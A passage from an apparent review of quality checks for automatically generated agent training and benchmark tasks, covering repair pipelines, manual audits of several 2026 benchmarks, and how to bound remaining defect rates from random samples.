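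The vote can also create new defects. If most of the models vote to change the instruction, the pipeline adopts the rewrite from the most confident of them. The five conditions concern only the scripts, so repeating them would not reveal a conflict between the new instruction and the old evaluator. The trial solves are the main protection against such conflicts.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their evaluators check only the final state and so cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. The model that looks at the final screen would probably miss the difference too.

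### Training on unverified tasks

Tan and colleagues tested their SKT pipeline by measuring its effect on training. They generated a comparable set of tasks and recorded attempts without verification or repair, then trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on that set and another on the verified set. On all four benchmarks, the unverified data lowered the model's average score and the verified data raised it. The two trained models' scores differed by 11.9 to 24.6 points.

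This is good evidence that the pipeline as a whole is useful. But it doesn't show how many of the unverified tasks were defective or which check made the difference, because the comparison removed every check at once.

SKT also checks the recorded attempts that the model learns to imitate, keeping only those that earn full marks and apply every required skill correctly. The unverified set presumably included failed attempts at sound tasks, and imitating those could lower a model's scores even if no task were defective. The researchers could isolate the effect of the task checks by training a model on successful attempts at unverified tasks. The WildAWM experiment removed one check at a time, so it is more informative about individual checks, although its differences were smaller.

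### What people found after the automatic checks

Manual review of tasks that have already passed the automatic checks provides further evidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, 2026) built SkillGenBench, which tests whether models can turn code repositories and long documents into reusable skills. They inspected 678 candidate tasks and kept 187, or 27.6%.

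Before this review, a strong model such as GPT-5 attempted each task with and without the source material. If the model passed at least 20% of the time without the material, or at least 50% of the time with it, the task went back for revision. The pipeline then wrote a reference skill and improved it with feedback from the tests. A task that still failed with this skill also went back.

These checks can favour tasks with incomplete instructions, as the paired attempts in CLI-Universe can. Here, feedback from the tests shaped the reference skill, so the skill could supply the missing details.

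The 72.4% that Zhou and colleagues did not keep is not a defect rate, because a task could fail review merely for being too easy. Their reviewers required moderate difficulty, a clear specification, objective scoring, tests that cover unusual cases, and consistent tests that do not leak answers. The paper gives no breakdown by reason. Reviewers also sent repairable tasks back for revision, so the 678 may include some tasks more than once.

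*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about what its reviewers changed. The benchmark contains 580 customer-service tasks in which the simulated customer may be anxious, frustrated or excited. The pipeline generated 2,266 candidates. A program replayed each candidate's reference series of actions, and a model decided the cases in which the replay was inconclusive. An agent then attempted the tasks with a simulated customer. After these stages, 884 remained for manual review.

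The reviewers corrected the reference solution in 101 tasks. Some solutions contained wrong values, some lacked a necessary action, and others included an unnecessary one. A replay can miss all three faults because it shows only that the actions run without errors. For example, if a customer asks to cancel one order and the reference solution cancels two, both cancellations may succeed.

The share of defective tasks depends on how many tasks the review that led to the 101 corrections covered. The paper's main text relates the corrections to the 580 final tasks, which gives 17%. Its appendix says the review covered all 884 tasks, which gives 11%. The appendix does not explain why the other 304 tasks were left out of the final set. If all 304 were also defective, the share would be 46% of the 884.

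Reviewers also changed 23 tasks in which the customer quoted an internal identifier that a real customer would not know, which is arguably a defect too. Another 23 rewrites should not count as defect fixes because they made tasks harder, for example by having a customer make a request on someone else's behalf.

The reviewers found and corrected the 101 errors, so the count measures how many errors the automatic checks missed, not how many remain in the benchmark. A review can also miss defects, as the first two audits of SWE-Bench Pro by Dan and colleagues did.

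### Estimating the remainder from a random sample

Developers can estimate how many defects remain without reading every task. They draw a random sample from the accepted tasks and have people examine each one closely. If a share p of the accepted tasks is defective, the probability that n randomly chosen tasks include no defective ones is about

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

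p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a sample of 100 tasks contains no defects, the 95% upper confidence bound on the defect rate is 2.95%. If 3% or more of the tasks were defective, a sample of 100 would contain no defects less than 5% of the time. For a sample of n tasks with no defects, the bound is approximately 3/n.

| Tasks examined, none defective | 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
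| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A sample of 100 tasks with no defects is compatible with up to 300 defective tasks in a set of 10,000. Finding defects in the sample raises the upper bound on the defect rate to 4.7% for one defect, 6.2% for two, and 10.2% for five.

Small samples can be falsely reassuring. In the first example, 36 of the 666 accepted tasks (5.4%) were defective, but a developer who examined 20 of them at random would find no defects about a third of the time. Even 100 tasks may not be enough to distinguish a 5.4% defect rate from the 10.3% rate with the weaker reviewer, since eight defects would be unsurprising at either rate.

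The bound also assumes that the people examining the sample find every defect. If they find only half, a sample of 100 tasks with no reported defects gives an upper bound of 5.9%. Related tasks weaken the evidence further. If the 100 tasks come from 20 templates and a template's fault affects every task built from it, the sample provides only 20 independent observations.

Careful examination takes a lot of work. *QUEST* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that research questions and write reports, describes an audit in which ten people shared the work of inspecting 100 tasks with objective answers and 100 open-ended ones. A single objective task could have more than 100 scoring criteria and over 2,000 lines of evaluator code, and take more than an hour to inspect.

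The auditors found six defects in the open-ended tasks: two incomplete instructions and four faults in the scoring criteria. They also found two faults in the recorded attempts, which are not defects in the tasks themselves. If the six defects were in different tasks, the share of defective tasks is probably between 3% and 12%. Two of the six were partly redundant criteria, which may have little effect on the scores.

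By checking a sample, people can also find a cause of defects that a program can remove. For *X-Coder*, which generates programming problems, people examined 150 tasks that had passed automatic checks of both solutions and tests. Of these tasks, 10% were not well defined, 12.7% (19 tasks) had a wrong reference solution, and 12.7% had wrong expected test outputs.

One fault accounted for 94% of the wrong outputs, apparently 18 of the 19 affected tasks. These tasks asked for a function without specifying a standard format for input and output, so their tests had empty expected outputs. The developers added a deterministic filter that rejects tasks with this pattern. If it removes those 18 tasks and nothing else, one of the remaining 132 still has wrong outputs, and the upper bound on the rate of wrong outputs is about 3.5%. But the developers chose the filter after seeing this sample, so it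 may work less well on other tasks. A fresh random sample of the filtered tasks would give a fairer estimate.
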